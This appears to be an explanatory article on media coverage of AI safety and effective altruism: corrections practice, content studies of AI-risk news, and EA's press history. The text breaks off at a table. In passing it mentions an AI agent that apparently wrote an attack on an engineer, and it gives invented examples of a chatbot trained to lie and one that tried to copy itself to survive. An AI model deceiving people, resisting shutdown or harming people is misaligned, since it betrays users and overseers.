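# How the media cover AI safety and effective altruism, and whether researchers can correct misreporting

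## AI safety, effective altruism and how a news story is made

AI safety is research and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence systems, including the loss of human control over them. Effective altruism, or EA, is a movement and a set of organisations whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. The media cover both, often in the same story, and people in both complain that the coverage is inaccurate. Some complaints are justified, but others come from people who dislike a fair story. Telling them apart takes some knowledge of both subjects and of how newsrooms work.

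### Two subjects in one story

The central technical problem in AI safety is alignment, or how to make AI systems keep furthering human values even when they match or exceed human abilities. *Effective altruism in depth*, the introduction on the EA movement's website, gives the usual argument for worrying about it. The leading laboratories aim to build AI at least as good as people at every task, and expert surveys suggest that this will more likely than not happen this century. Such systems could speed up technological progress dramatically, and people who could not govern them might then have as little control over the future as chimpanzees have over theirs. That would be an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster, and the field calls the risk of one an existential risk. A sceptic can reject any step of the argument, since the machines may not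 arrive, or may prove easy enough to steer.

AI safety is awkward for journalists to cover because the worst harm lies in the future, so a story needs a current event to report. Examples in *Public communication on AI safety*, a running list of posts on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, include an open letter asking for a pause in giant AI experiments, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and a series of departures from OpenAI.

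Effective altruism (EA) is older as a public cause and harder to define. Staff of Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income, and of the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours coined the phrase in 2012 when they founded the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), according to Giving What We Can's *What is effective altruism?*. CEA now handles much of the movement's press work but does not run the movement. *Find the best ways to help others* defines EA as a philosophy and a movement, and many separate charities and organisations draw on its ideas.

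Effective altruists look for problems that are large, tractable and neglected, which leads them to an odd-looking mix of causes, including malaria nets, caged hens, pandemics and AI. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that nets can save a child's life for about $5,500, while the government of a rich country will often spend more than $1 million to save one. An article about effective altruism could therefore be about mosquito nets or the end of the world.

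Reporters have grounds for treating AI safety and EA together. Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker known as Open Philanthropy until 2025, is a large funder of both, and some of the same people are involved in both. By the movement's account, the AI pioneer Stuart Russell and others inspired by EA founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, and EA-inspired people helped to start alignment teams at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. That account deserves some caution because the movement has an interest in claiming the credit, but critics have drawn the same connection. In January 2024 a forum user catalogued reports on the ties between EA and AI safety in Washington, many of them from the news site Politico.

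AI safety and effective altruism (EA) are less closely linked than news coverage can suggest. Most EA causes have nothing to do with AI, and many people who work on AI safety have no part in EA. For example, the British government held an international summit on AI safety in 2023. A reporter who shows that a laboratory took a grant from an EA-inspired foundation still needs separate evidence that the laboratory's researchers share the foundation's philosophy. This distinction has mattered more since November 2022, when the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange of the EA donor Sam Bankman-Fried, linked EA to a scandal.

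### From source to republication

A news story starts with material from a source, such as a paper, a press release, an interview, a leaked document or a clip on social media. A reporter pitches and writes the story, an editor decides whether to run it and what to change, and someone gives it a headline. Other outlets then pick it up, sometimes word for word.

A news story can repeat an error from its source. In April 2011 the Associated Press (AP), an agency whose stories other outlets run, reported that General Electric would repay a $3.2 billion tax refund to the US Treasury. The agency withdrew the story 35 minutes later because the press release behind it was a hoax (KUNC, *AP Kills Story Based On Fake Press Release About GE's Taxes*, 2011).

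More often the trouble comes from how a newsroom handles a story. In September 2024 Rich Lowry, the editor of the conservative magazine *National Review*, stumbled between "migrants" and "immigrants" on a talk show, and some viewers thought they heard a racial slur. A reporter at NPR, the American public radio network, saw the argument on social media and pitched a story about it. NPR ran the piece under a headline in which Lowry "appears to use racial slur". Several hours later its editors moved Lowry's denial to the first paragraph and wrote a new headline about a mispronunciation. Kelly McBride, NPR's public editor (an in-house critic who takes up audience complaints), and her colleague Amaris Castillo reconstructed these events in NPR's *When the facts are right, but the story is wrong* (2024). Two and a half hours before the story went up, NPR's own media correspondent, David Folkenflik,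 had posted that Lowry merely tripped over his words, but the reporter had not seen the post. Folkenflik told McBride and Castillo that he did not think there was a story at all.

Folkenflik is a beat reporter, one who covers a single subject continuously. A generalist moves from subject to subject and has to learn each one in a day or less. A beat reporter is more likely to notice that a viral claim is poorly supported, or that a "new" finding is three years old, but can still make mistakes. In February 2026 the technology site Ars Technica published a story about an AI agent that had apparently written an attack on a software engineer, Scott Shambaugh. The story included quotations that Shambaugh had never said or written. Benj Edwards, one of the story's two writers, said he had been ill and rushing, and had mistaken a ChatGPT paraphrase of Shambaugh's blog for the real text, according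 to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*. Futurism, which identified Edwards as the site's senior AI reporter, confirmed that Ars Technica had dismissed him.

Editors write the headlines at print publications, and reporters rarely see them beforehand, according to the Columbia Journalism Review, which says every print journalist sooner or later tells an angry source "I don't write the headlines." Post Alley's *The Bottom Line* (2026) says an anonymous copy editor writes them. A journalism lesson at North Dakota State University warns students that readers do not know this and blame the reporter. Practice varies, though. In a column carried by NHPR (2025), NPR staff described an editor and reporter settling on a headline together. At the Connecticut newspaper The Day, reporters now suggest headlines for breaking news and online stories,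 and whoever posts the story often leaves the suggestion unchanged, according to a staff writer's article, *Is this a good headline?*. So a researcher who objects to a headline cannot tell from the byline who wrote it, and the reporter may well agree with the complaint and need to pass it on to someone else.

Errors in a published story can spread to other outlets. ProPublica, a nonprofit investigative newsroom, reported in February 2017 that Gina Haspel, whom President Trump later nominated to head the CIA, had run a secret prison in Thailand while interrogators waterboarded a detainee there, but she had not yet arrived at the time. When ProPublica retracted the claim in March 2018, NPR had to add corrections or editor's notes to four items of its own. Some of the four had never mentioned ProPublica by name, according to WPSU, a public radio station in Pennsylvania, so a search for ProPublica's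 name would have missed them.

In a news report, the writer sets out what happened and attributes judgements to named people, while in an opinion piece the writer argues for their own judgement but must still get dates and quotations right. Coverage of EA has plenty of both. *Effective altruism in the media*, another list of posts on the EA Forum, includes news reports on FTX, a Washington Post editorial on Bankman-Fried's failed philanthropy, a satirical television segment on a shrimp-welfare charity, and a New York Times opinion piece on longtermism (the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority) by William MacAskill, one of EA's founders. It also lists Kelsey Piper's 2018 announcement of Future Perfect, a department of the news site Vox that was to cover the world from an effective altruist perspective. People in the movement therefore write some of its coverage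 themselves.

### Corrections, editor's notes and retractions

A correction is a published notice that identifies an error in a story and gives the right fact. An editor's note is text that the outlet adds to a story to give context or a denial, and it may leave the original claim in place. A retraction is a publisher's withdrawal of a whole story.

The New York Times treats errors of fact differently from lapses in fairness. Philip B. Corbett, then its standards editor, told Gabriel Snyder for CJR's *the Times corrects factual errors. What about bigger controversies?* (2020) that the paper corrects factual errors, but typically publishes an editor's note when it failed to ask somebody for a response or a story left readers with the wrong impression. *Be Transparent About Corrections*, from the American public broadcaster PBS, makes a similar distinction and tells producers not to call a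 correction an "editor's note" or "clarification". The Concord Monitor (2025), in a piece on how newsrooms handle mistakes, quotes AP's rule that a correction must always be labelled "correction".

Editors have a reason to prefer the softer label. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told the same newspaper that his 2023 paper with colleagues found that corrections improve readers' understanding of a story but lower their trust in the outlet. He thinks corrections are still well worth making, though an editor worried about the outlet's reputation might disagree. Outlets also don't always follow the rules. After ProPublica's reversal, the Times admitted that its own Haspel story was inaccurate but published an editor's note instead of a correction, as iMediaEthics' *New York Times adds Editor's Note* reports. Sometimes outlets change a story without any label. The Times once rewrote the opening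 of a story on Hillary Clinton's email after her aides disputed it with a reporter, and told readers only later that it should have run a correction, according to Mediaite's *New York Times Runs Editor’s Note Explaining Clinton Email Story Discrepencies*.

An editor's note can also leave a researcher worse off than no note. In October 2019 the Times reported, based on eight receipts, that the leader of the Islamic State had paid a rival jihadist group to hide him. Specialists objected within a day; some of the receipts were older than the group. The story said that the researcher Aymenn Jawad al-Tamimi had checked all eight. He said that he had seen only four, and after reading the rest he concluded that none was authentic. The Times changed "eight" to "four", published a second article on the dispute, and linked to it in a note at the top of the original. A spokesperson told Snyder that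 this gave readers the fullest account possible. But in June 2020 the original still said that al-Tamimi had found no sign of forgery, a conclusion he had rejected.

Retraction leaves less room for that. Ars Technica took down its whole story about Shambaugh and apologised to him in a note from its editor-in-chief. (404 Media dates the removal to the day of publication; TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* puts it two days later.)

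### Four kinds of complaint

People who dislike a story about themselves tend to call it inaccurate, whatever is wrong with it. Corbett told Snyder that readers write in to say a story is "all wrong", and he wonders whether they just think its premise is stupid. Sorting the complaints by type helps. The examples here and the Larkfield Institute are invented.

- A false fact: "Larkfield researchers trained the chatbot to lie," when they had only tested a chatbot that another company trained.
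- Missing context: "The chatbot tried to copy itself in eight of ten trials," with no mention that the researchers had ordered it to survive at any cost.
- An unfavourable frame: "Billionaires' pet cause gets a new laboratory," above a story in which every fact, the billionaire's grant included, is right.
- A judgement the subject dislikes: "Larkfield's talk of extinction distracts from the harm that AI does today."

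A frame is the angle a story takes on its subject, such as "rogue machine" or "billionaires' pet cause". From here on, misreporting means a checkable false statement, or an omission that gives readers a false belief about a checkable matter. The claim that nobody trained the lie and the omission of the order to survive both qualify. The billionaire headline and the remark about extinction do not, because they contain no error that Larkfield's staff could point to, though the staff can still answer them with an argument or a letter to the editor.

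The boundary between framing and fact can be hard to draw, and the Lowry story is a borderline case. NPR's standards editor said that nothing in the first version was factually wrong but that the framing had been unfair. McBride and Castillo called it inaccurate. By the definition used here, they have the stronger case, because whether Lowry said the word could be checked, Folkenflik had checked it against the tape, and the original headline pushed readers towards the wrong answer. NPR added a correction note after McBride and Castillo's column appeared. A useful test is whether the person complaining can name the belief that readers will take away and the evidence that it is false. "This implies that the model acted without instructions, and here is the instruction" passes this test, while "This makes us look like a cult" does not.

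Critical coverage can pass every check of this kind. Reporting on FTX badly damaged effective altruism, but the damage doesn't show that the reporting was wrong. Most complaints about coverage come from the people covered, who know the facts best but also have the most reason to want favorable coverage. So any account of a disputed case should include the outlet's side.

A researcher who has found a real error in a story faces two questions. The first is whether it can be corrected after publication, and corrected in full, which even professionals struggle to achieve. In October 2019 Glenn Kessler, who ran the Washington Post's fact-checking column, showed that a front-page Times story had misdated and misdescribed Joe Biden's dealings with Ukraine over a loan guarantee. The Times corrected the date in mid-November, within hours of a series of posts by Kessler that went viral, and told Snyder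 that as far as it knew nobody there had heard of Kessler's complaint before. Kessler had pointed out that other news organizations were still repeating the mistake. The second question is whether a correction changes what the same journalist, the same outlet or the press at large later publishes about the subject.

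## What news coverage of AI risk says, as measured

To tell whether a correction changed later coverage, researchers need to know what the coverage was like before. Impressions are unreliable because people who follow AI remember the worst headlines. Content analysis is more reliable because researchers define a sample of articles, code them by fixed rules and count the results. Several teams have done this for AI news, mostly by computer. Their results show which dangers the news reports, but not whether it reports them correctly.

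### Before and after ChatGPT

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) reviewed earlier studies of AI news and found that a majority described the coverage as positive overall. Most of those earlier studies relied on newspapers such as the New York Times, and nearly all predate ChatGPT.

For their own study, the three Swedish researchers collected 5,846 articles mentioning AI from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites without a paywall, including the BBC, the Daily Mail, Fox News, Forbes and the Times of India. The sample covers the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022.

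The researchers coded the articles with frame semantics, a method from linguistics. A frame here is the scene a word brings to mind and the roles in it, rather than a journalist's angle on a story. "Warn", for example, brings to mind somebody who warns and something they warn about. In the sentence "Why are artists warning against using AI-generated images?", the software identifies "warning", assigns the frame *Warning*, and labels "artists" as the Speaker and "against using AI-generated images?" as the Topic. It did this for 49,120 sentences about AI, which let the researchers count frames rather than individual words.

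The average number of articles a month rose from 132 to 842, a little over sixfold, though the abstract describes the increase as tenfold. The share of articles with at least one danger-related frame rose from 37.7% to 44.8%, and the share of all frames that were *Warning* tripled.

A sentence can contain a danger word without presenting AI as the danger, for example if it describes software that catches fraudsters. Two annotators therefore read 400 of the danger sentences, half from before the launch and half from after. They judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35% and 31% of the earlier sentences, respectively, and in 64% and 67.5% of the later ones. They found existential risk in 23 and 21 of the 200 earlier sentences and in 33 and 35 of the 200 later ones. Mentions of job losses rose from 6 and 5 to 11 and 16, and mentions of crime and cheating from 9 and 4 to 17 and 16. The largest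 group of later sentences, 56 by one count and 61 by the other, mentioned the risks or dangers of AI without specifying any.

Extinction therefore came up two or three times as often as jobs in these sentences. But mentions of other dangers grew faster, so existential risk fell from about a third to about a quarter of the sentences that present AI as a danger. The method also favours dramatic dangers, since the researchers' list of danger frames includes killing, weapons and catastrophe, and their categories don't include bias or privacy.

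Some of the change may come from a shift in which outlets were covering AI. Only about 1% of the Fox News articles in the sample date from before the launch, as do 3.5% of those on MSN, which republishes other outlets' stories. A newsroom that started covering AI in 2023 will probably write about it differently from Forbes, which had covered it all along. Ryazanov and colleagues compared the two periods as wholes, so their figures cannot separate a change in tone from a change in outlets.

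### Which risks the news reports

In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos studied what kinds of harm the news attributes to AI. They searched GDELT, a global database of online news, for English-language articles from January 2022 to October 2024, and managed to download 42,853 from national news sites. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, picked out the articles that describe an effect of AI on people or society and summarised every negative effect in them. That left 16,312 articles from 27 countries. Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 of the summaries into categories by hand, and GPT-4o sorted the rest.

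| Risk reported | Share of the 16,312 articles |
|---|---|
| Economic harm, including job losses | 25.3% |
| Deception and manipulation, especially in politics | 18.5% |
| Harm to mental health, over-reliance, loss of human creativity | 14.2% |
| Privacy | 13.6% |
| Discrimination and bias | 13.0% |
| Harmful content, such as hate speech or child abuse material | 8.3% |
| Existential risk | 7.2% |
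| Environmental harm | 1.9% |

The shares overlap because one article can report several harms. Existential risk ranks near the bottom, even though the category includes loss of control and AI that works against human interests as well as extinction. The shares are percentages of the articles that report some harm. Existential risk appears in a little under 3% of all the AI articles the team downloaded.

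The figures are rough. The researchers compared GPT-4o's labels with their own using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of true cases the model catches with the share of its labels that are right. The average was 0.60, so they kept only the six of twelve broad categories in which the model caught at least 70% of the true cases. Existential risk was one of the six. A share of 7.2% could easily be 6% or 9%, but is very unlikely to be 25%.

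*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), by the same researchers, covers six countries and uses a different set of categories, taken from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines 56 existing lists of AI risks. GPT-4o agreed with the human labels much better here, with an F1 of 0.90. Of the 7,983 articles from American outlets, 37% reported socioeconomic or environmental harm and 31% reported malicious use, such as fraud and propaganda. Discrimination and toxic content appeared in 20%, misinformation from AI systems in 19.5%, and privacy and security risks in 14%. In British outlets, malicious use was slightly more common, at 38%, than socioeconomic and environmental harm, at 37%.

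This study has no separate category for existential risk, which it groups with unreliable chatbots and decisions that nobody can explain under "AI system safety, failures and limitations". That category accounts for 20% of the American articles, so the figure is not the share of coverage about rogue AI.

Differences between countries should also be read with caution, because a country's results can largely reflect one newspaper's website. The Daily Maverick published 148 of the 206 South African articles, and the Jerusalem Post published 190 of the 266 Israeli articles.

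Allaham and colleagues also compared outlets by political bias, using ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. In the 27-country sample, existential risk appeared in 9.1% of articles from right-biased outlets and 6.8% of those from left-biased ones. The gap is widest in Oceania, where it appeared in 23.1% of articles from right-biased outlets, but that figure is based on very few articles and could be three out of thirteen.

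In the American part of the six-country sample, right-biased outlets reported discrimination and toxicity more often than left-biased ones, in 36.1% of articles compared with 24.9%. The examples explain this surprising result. Right-biased outlets complained that Google's Gemini had drawn the founding fathers as people of colour and that ChatGPT favoured leftists. Left-biased outlets reported on mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour and on the wrongful arrest of a pregnant woman after a facial recognition error. On malicious use, each side worried that AI would spread the other side's propaganda. On system safety, right-biased outlets wrote about extinction and loss of control, while left-biased ones wrote about chatbots whose guardrails break easily.

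The two studies support each other less than they seem to. They have the same authors and use the same database, dates and model (GPT-4o), so a flaw in the method would affect both.

### The technology press

Specialist sites write for people who like technology, and their coverage looks more positive. *A Longitudinal Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Coverage in Technology-Focused News Media* (2025) covers 22,230 articles published between 2006 and July 2024 on the AI pages of ten sites, including Wired, The Verge and TechCrunch. Two researchers in South Carolina used a topic model, a program that finds groups of words that often occur together and treats each article as a mixture of those groups. A person then names each group, so one with "startup", "investor" and "funding" among its most common words became "investment". A second program scored the text as positive, neutral or negative.

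From November 2022 on, business and investment was the most frequent topic, and governance and regulation had become prominent. No topic for existential risk or loss of control emerged. The sites may still have covered these subjects, because a model with 14 topics can easily fail to separate out a subject that takes up 3% of the articles.

Coverage was positive on the whole, though the positive and negative shares both rose after 2022, which the researchers read as a sign of polarisation. The monthly scores are hard to believe. The average article was 67% positive in April 2024 and more than half negative in July. An unstable measure is a more likely explanation than a change of opinion at ten newsrooms within three months, since the sentiment program was trained on some 58 million tweets and the researchers describe no check of its scores against human readers.

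### What the counts miss

None of these studies tests whether a story is true. GPT-4o would put the false story about the invented Larkfield Institute's lying chatbot in some category of harm, and would probably put a correct version in the same one. Missing context is even harder to detect, because a program can code only the words in the story. So even a well-measured rise in alarming coverage does not show that misreporting has risen, and low numbers for existential risk do not show that the stories about it are accurate.

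The software also has trouble detecting a writer's attitude. If an article quotes a warning about extinction in order to mock it, the software may still count it as reporting the risk. Even human coders disagree on subtle questions. When the Swedish team's annotators looked for language that makes AI sound human, they agreed on only 65% of the earlier sentences and 59.5% of the later ones. The social scientist often thought the wording implied that the machine had a mind, while the computer scientist read it as ordinary technical terms. Many complaints from researchers are about this kind of wording.

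Article counts give a magazine cover story the same weight as an article nobody read. A topic's share of coverage can also stay the same while the number of articles about it grows. Ryazanov and colleagues found that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks, appeared in about 1.9% of articles in both the half-year before ChatGPT's release and the half-year after, but the number of those articles rose from 15 to 100.

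All these samples end by October 2024, so they say nothing about the last two years of coverage.

### Why the coverage is negative, according to journalists

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has studied public debate about technology for two decades, asked well-known AI reporters why AI coverage is so dark. She published some of their answers in the Freethink article *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*.

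Some of the journalists attributed negative coverage to readers, including Matthew Hutson of the New Yorker, who said that people pay more attention to threats than to good news. Others, including Ryan Heath, then at Axios, pointed to the journalist's job. "There's no accountability in congratulating a company for achieving great AI," said Heath, who also thought it unsurprising that negative scenarios get more clicks. Several pointed to the subject. Hutson said that AI, unlike social media, could have agency of its own, and Will Knight of Wired stressed how little anyone knows about where it is heading. Benj Edwards, then at Ars Technica, said that a lifetime of films about AI taking over had primed everybody to expect it. Karen Hao, then at the Wall Street Journal, said that people can see the present harms and so fear what later misuse might bring.

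Some anecdotal evidence supports the explanation from clicks. Steve Rose, a Guardian writer, posted in 2023 that the paper's piece on worst-case scenarios for AI had drawn five times as many readers as its companion on best cases. He later deleted the post. If that ratio held everywhere, the 7.2% of harm stories that mention existential risk would get about 28% of the reading. One deleted post can't establish that the ratio is typical, but the calculation suggests how the subject could feel much bigger than its share of articles.

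Weiss-Blatt herself thinks that the press spreads panic. She calls the coverage of 2023 "mass hysteria", citing a TIME cover from that June, "The End of Humanity", and an analysis of British headlines from early 2023 in which only 13% concerned positive uses of AI. She mainly objects that reporters quote warnings of catastrophe without mentioning the two movements behind many of them, effective altruism and the rationality movement, an overlapping community that grew up around the online forum LessWrong. She wants reporters to ask who is giving the warning, what ideas shaped it and who pays for their work.

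These are good questions, and a reporter could ask them without accepting the rest of her case, though the source of a warning doesn't settle whether it is right. She is a critic of the people she calls doomers, and her evidence is largely the most striking headlines. The counts support her on the alarm of early 2023, but not the idea that extinction dominates the news about AI's harms.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

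Critics also say the same coverage crowds out discussion of harms that are already happening. In 2023 an editorial in *Nature* told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", and the Washington Post published a similar piece a week later. *Big bang, low bar* discusses both pieces and disputes the case for setting existential risk aside.

The claim that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms assumes that such talk has some effect, such as more hype and investment or a bigger platform for technology executives, and that this effect draws effort away from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers these steps one at a time and finds most of them weak. For example, a simpler explanation for the investment is that ChatGPT attracted the money, and the rush to build then made more people worry. The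 paper concedes that executives who resist regulation while promising to regulate themselves could distract from current harms. So could talk that stays abstract, concerns only systems that do not exist yet, and openly plays down current harms.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the distraction claim on individual readers in three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. They preregistered the experiments, recording their plans in advance so that they could not pick a favourable analysis later. Participants saw one of three kinds of news headline, which presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or stressed its benefits. If the claim were right, people who read the catastrophic headlines should have become less worried about harms such as bias and misinformation.

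The headlines raised participants' concern about catastrophe without changing their concern about present harms, which was much greater to begin with. Hoes announced the result by saying that people put current threats ahead of "sci-fi doom". *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* objects to that phrase, but points out that any bias it reveals against people who warn of extinction would have worked against the finding.

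The experiment is strong evidence on a narrow question. It measured what people said after reading headlines in a survey, which may differ from the effect of months of news. It also could not measure what happens inside institutions. A minister with limited time or a foundation with a limited budget could neglect present harms even if every voter cared about both present and long-term risks. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of research, says the result counts against a simple version of the claim about individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Hoes is also careful in the University of Zurich's account of the study, where she says that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

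The claim that talk of extinction crowds out attention to other AI harms looks weak for the press, the only institution the content analyses cover. In the 27-country sample, economic harm, deception, privacy and discrimination each appear far more often than existential risk. In the Swedish sample, reporting on jobs and crime grew alongside reporting on extinction. There might have been even more coverage of bias without the talk of extinction, and counts of published articles can't rule that out.

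People who want the public to worry about AI have begun to doubt the extinction message for a different reason. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), several of whom work in advocacy and campaigning, argue that it has not produced sustained mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about their own deaths. They say concern rises when the message is about jobs, relationships and mental health.

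## How coverage of effective altruism changed from 2013 to 2026

The studies that count AI news do not track effective altruism, so its press history has to be pieced together from individual articles. Well-known articles show what prominent writers claimed at the time, but not how typical those claims were. In 2013, coverage featured generous young traders. TIME put the movement on its cover in 2022, and coverage then turned to fraud and political influence.

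### Generous traders, 2013 to 2021

In May 2013 Dylan Matthews of the Washington Post published "Join Wall Street. Save the world.", a profile of Jason Trigg, an MIT graduate who had joined a high-frequency trading firm so that he could give away about half his pay, much of it for malaria nets. Effective altruists call this earning to give. A few days later David Brooks replied in the New York Times with "The Way to Produce a Person", warning that taking a job only to pay for a distant good can change the person who does it. In 2015 the Times columnist Nicholas Kristof wrote a more favorable piece, "The Trader Who Donates Half His Pay", about Matt Wage, a former student of the philosopher Peter Singer.

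These writers were arguing about how a clever young person should live, so they had little reason to ask who funded the movement or whom it influenced. The traders made good stories but were never typical, and effective altruists have disputed the emphasis on earning to give for years.

AI entered the coverage in August 2015, when Matthews, by then at Vox, attended an EA conference at Google. In "I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity. I came away … worried", he complained that talk of AI catastrophe was crowding out global poverty. Matthews liked the movement, and he made this complaint well before hostile reporters did.

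### The summer of 2022

Coverage was warmest in August 2022, when William MacAskill published *What We Owe the Future*, his book on longtermism. TIME put the movement on its cover with "Want to Do More Good? This Movement Might Have the Answer". In it, Naina Bajekal took the ideas seriously and described the personal strain of living by them. Matthews asked in Vox how EA "went from a niche movement to a billion-dollar force" and how the money was affecting it. In the New Yorker, Gideon Lewis-Kraus profiled MacAskill as "The Reluctant Prophet of Effective Altruism" and asked whether followers who now feared runaway AI had lost their way.

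Members of the movement were pleased. One forum user, used to journalists calling EA a cult or mocking tech workers, found the articles unusually nuanced. Another had complaints about the New Yorker piece, including that it made too much of the length of a podcast interview with FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried, which ran three hours, as is normal for that podcast.

Opponents agreed with supporters that the coverage was favourable, so it probably was. The article excerpted in the Center for Genetics and Society's *Fraud, Lies, Exploitation and Eugenic Fantasies* calls longtermism bizarre and potentially dangerous, and complains that the book and the movement still got mostly favourable coverage.

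### FTX

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. Bankman-Fried and his colleagues had used customers' money to prop up Alameda Research, his trading firm, and about $8 billion was missing. Two days later Nicholas Kulish wrote in the New York Times that the collapse "casts a pall on a philanthropy movement". That week Kelsey Piper of Vox published "Sam Bankman-Fried tries to explain himself", based on messages in which Bankman-Fried more or less agreed that his talk of ethics had been a front. He said afterwards that he had not meant the messages for publication.

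The most damaging article appeared in TIME in March 2023, seven months after the magazine's friendly cover. Charlotte Alter reported that former Alameda colleagues had repeatedly warned EA leaders, including MacAskill, about Bankman-Fried's conduct years before the collapse. The warnings concerned his honesty and management at Alameda, and FTX did not yet exist when the colleagues left the firm in 2018. MacAskill declined to answer Alter's questions while an outside investigation was under way. He discussed FTX on two podcasts in 2024, which CEA's communications team announced in *Recent and upcoming media related to EA* (Emma_2, 2024). The same week, CEA's chief executive, Zachary Robinson, published an op-ed on Bankman-Fried and the continuing value of EA.

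Many effective altruists resented seeing their movement in stories about a crypto fraud, but the connection was real. In *Going Infinite*, his 2023 book on Bankman-Fried, Michael Lewis reported that Alameda's first employees and only initial investors were effective altruists. By Lewis's account, which the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *This Is Effective Altruism* summarises, Bankman-Fried needed people he could trust not to steal, and found them in the movement. This shows that EA helped Alameda get started, but hiring records can't settle the harder question of whether EA's philosophy led to the fraud.

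### OpenAI's board

On 17 November 2023, two weeks after a jury convicted Bankman-Fried, OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within five days. The Wall Street Journal's "How a Fervent Belief Split Silicon Valley—and Fueled the Blowup at OpenAI" called the affair another blow to effective altruism. Semafor ran "The AI industry turns against its favorite philosophy". The investor Vinod Khosla wrote in The Information that the directors had misapplied their "religion". But The Economist concluded that companies' internal structures cannot police a technology and that governments must, and the Financial Times quoted an entrepreneur who thought the board principled and brave.

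The EA explanation had some basis, since two of the four directors who removed Altman, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to the movement. But the board's stated reason was that Altman had not been candid with it. A law firm that OpenAI hired to investigate concluded in March 2024 that the cause was a breakdown of trust, not concern about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI published only a summary of that review, so it isn't conclusive, but it counts against the idea that a belief about AI doom drove the decision.

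The simple version still appeared in the press two years later. Semafor's media editor, Max Tani, wrote in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (2025) that "the effective altruists who helped found the organization" had tried to oust Altman. Neither Toner nor McCauley helped found OpenAI. The only founder among the four board members who removed Altman was Ilya Sutskever, a computer scientist with no known role in the movement.

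### Politico and the Horizon fellows

A month before the OpenAI affair, Brendan Bordelon of Politico published "How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington". The article was about Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, which managed the giving of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Bordelon reported that it had funded fellows who worked on AI in congressional offices and federal agencies, through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. The charge was that this network steered lawmakers towards focusing on speculative catastrophes and requiring licences for the most advanced AI, and that licences would protect leading companies, some with ties to the funder.

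Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that rules aimed at the most advanced models would burden only companies with vast resources, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and would give an advantage to start-ups and independent researchers, who build less dangerous systems. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had advised the Biden White House, told Bordelon that limits on who may do risky work would instead favor today's leading companies.

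The story's claims about money are accurate. Levine, replying on licensing, disputed the policy's effect but not the grants, and one forum member who called Politico's coverage bad still agreed that the funding and the influence in Congress were real. Outside organizations have long paid for such placements. The American Association for the Advancement of Science, for example, has sent scientists to Congress since 1973. But a single funder with a strong view on the policy in question is a legitimate story. In December Bordelon reported that the think tank RAND, which had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year, had played a key role in President Biden's executive order on AI.

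The headline exaggerates, because a few fellows in government offices do not amount to a takeover. The dispute over licences is unresolved. Levine and Venkatasubramanian could both be partly right, since a rule can cost big companies the most money and still keep small ones out.

EA readers also objected that the article quoted Venkatasubramanian asking what basis the fears of catastrophe had but offered no answer, although effective altruists had published thousands of pages on the question. A reader could easily conclude that nobody had made an argument, which is demonstrably false even if the arguments are bad. This is the part of the article that comes closest to misreporting. One forum user suggested that a reporter new to the subject may well have started with the Wired essay "Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'", which was the first Google result for "effective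 altruism AI" at the time.

### A label in the politics of AI

After the OpenAI affair, a forum post pointed out that animal welfare had until then been the only EA cause with an organised lobby against it. The post predicted that AI would soon become another, because people with a lot of money at stake in AI would treat stories about it differently from stories about malaria.

By late 2025, Tani was describing a media war between "accelerationists", who want fast development and have the support of OpenAI and the Trump administration, and people who want more guardrails, including effective altruists. He reported that allies of the accelerationists had worked to show reporters where EA money reached Democratic staff. He mentioned Politico's 2023 story in that context but did not claim that they had supplied it. Around the time he began asking questions for his own article, the conservative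 Washington Examiner published a critical piece about an AI journalism fellowship and its donors.

Tani also reported that Politico's series had bothered Open Philanthropy, and that it had recently hired more staff with experience in political communications and renamed itself Coefficient Giving. He did not say that the stories prompted the new name. The organisation gave a different reason in its announcement, which was that it wanted to work with many donors besides Moskovitz and Tuna. Both motives are plausible. Coefficient Giving's director of communications by then was Naina Bajekal, who had written TIME's cover story in 2022. She told Tani that the organisation saw AI as having enormous potential and some unprecedented risks, and that this view was common sense and shared by leaders across the political spectrum.

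### What the public noticed

Most measurements of public opinion of EA come from Rethink Priorities, a research group that works for funders and organisations in the movement's causes. It surveyed 6,130 American adults in April 2022, before FTX collapsed, for *How many people have heard of effective altruism?* It repeated the survey with 4,890 adults for *Pulse 2024* and with about 5,600 in early 2025.

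Asking people whether they have heard of EA is unreliable because some people guess. In both later surveys, 12% ticked "effective altruism" on a list, but 8% ticked "globally neutral advocacy", which the researchers had made up. So the researchers asked people to explain effective altruism and sorted the explanations by a strict and a looser standard.

| Survey | Had heard of EA, strict standard | Had heard of EA, looser standard | Of those who had not: liked / disliked a short description |
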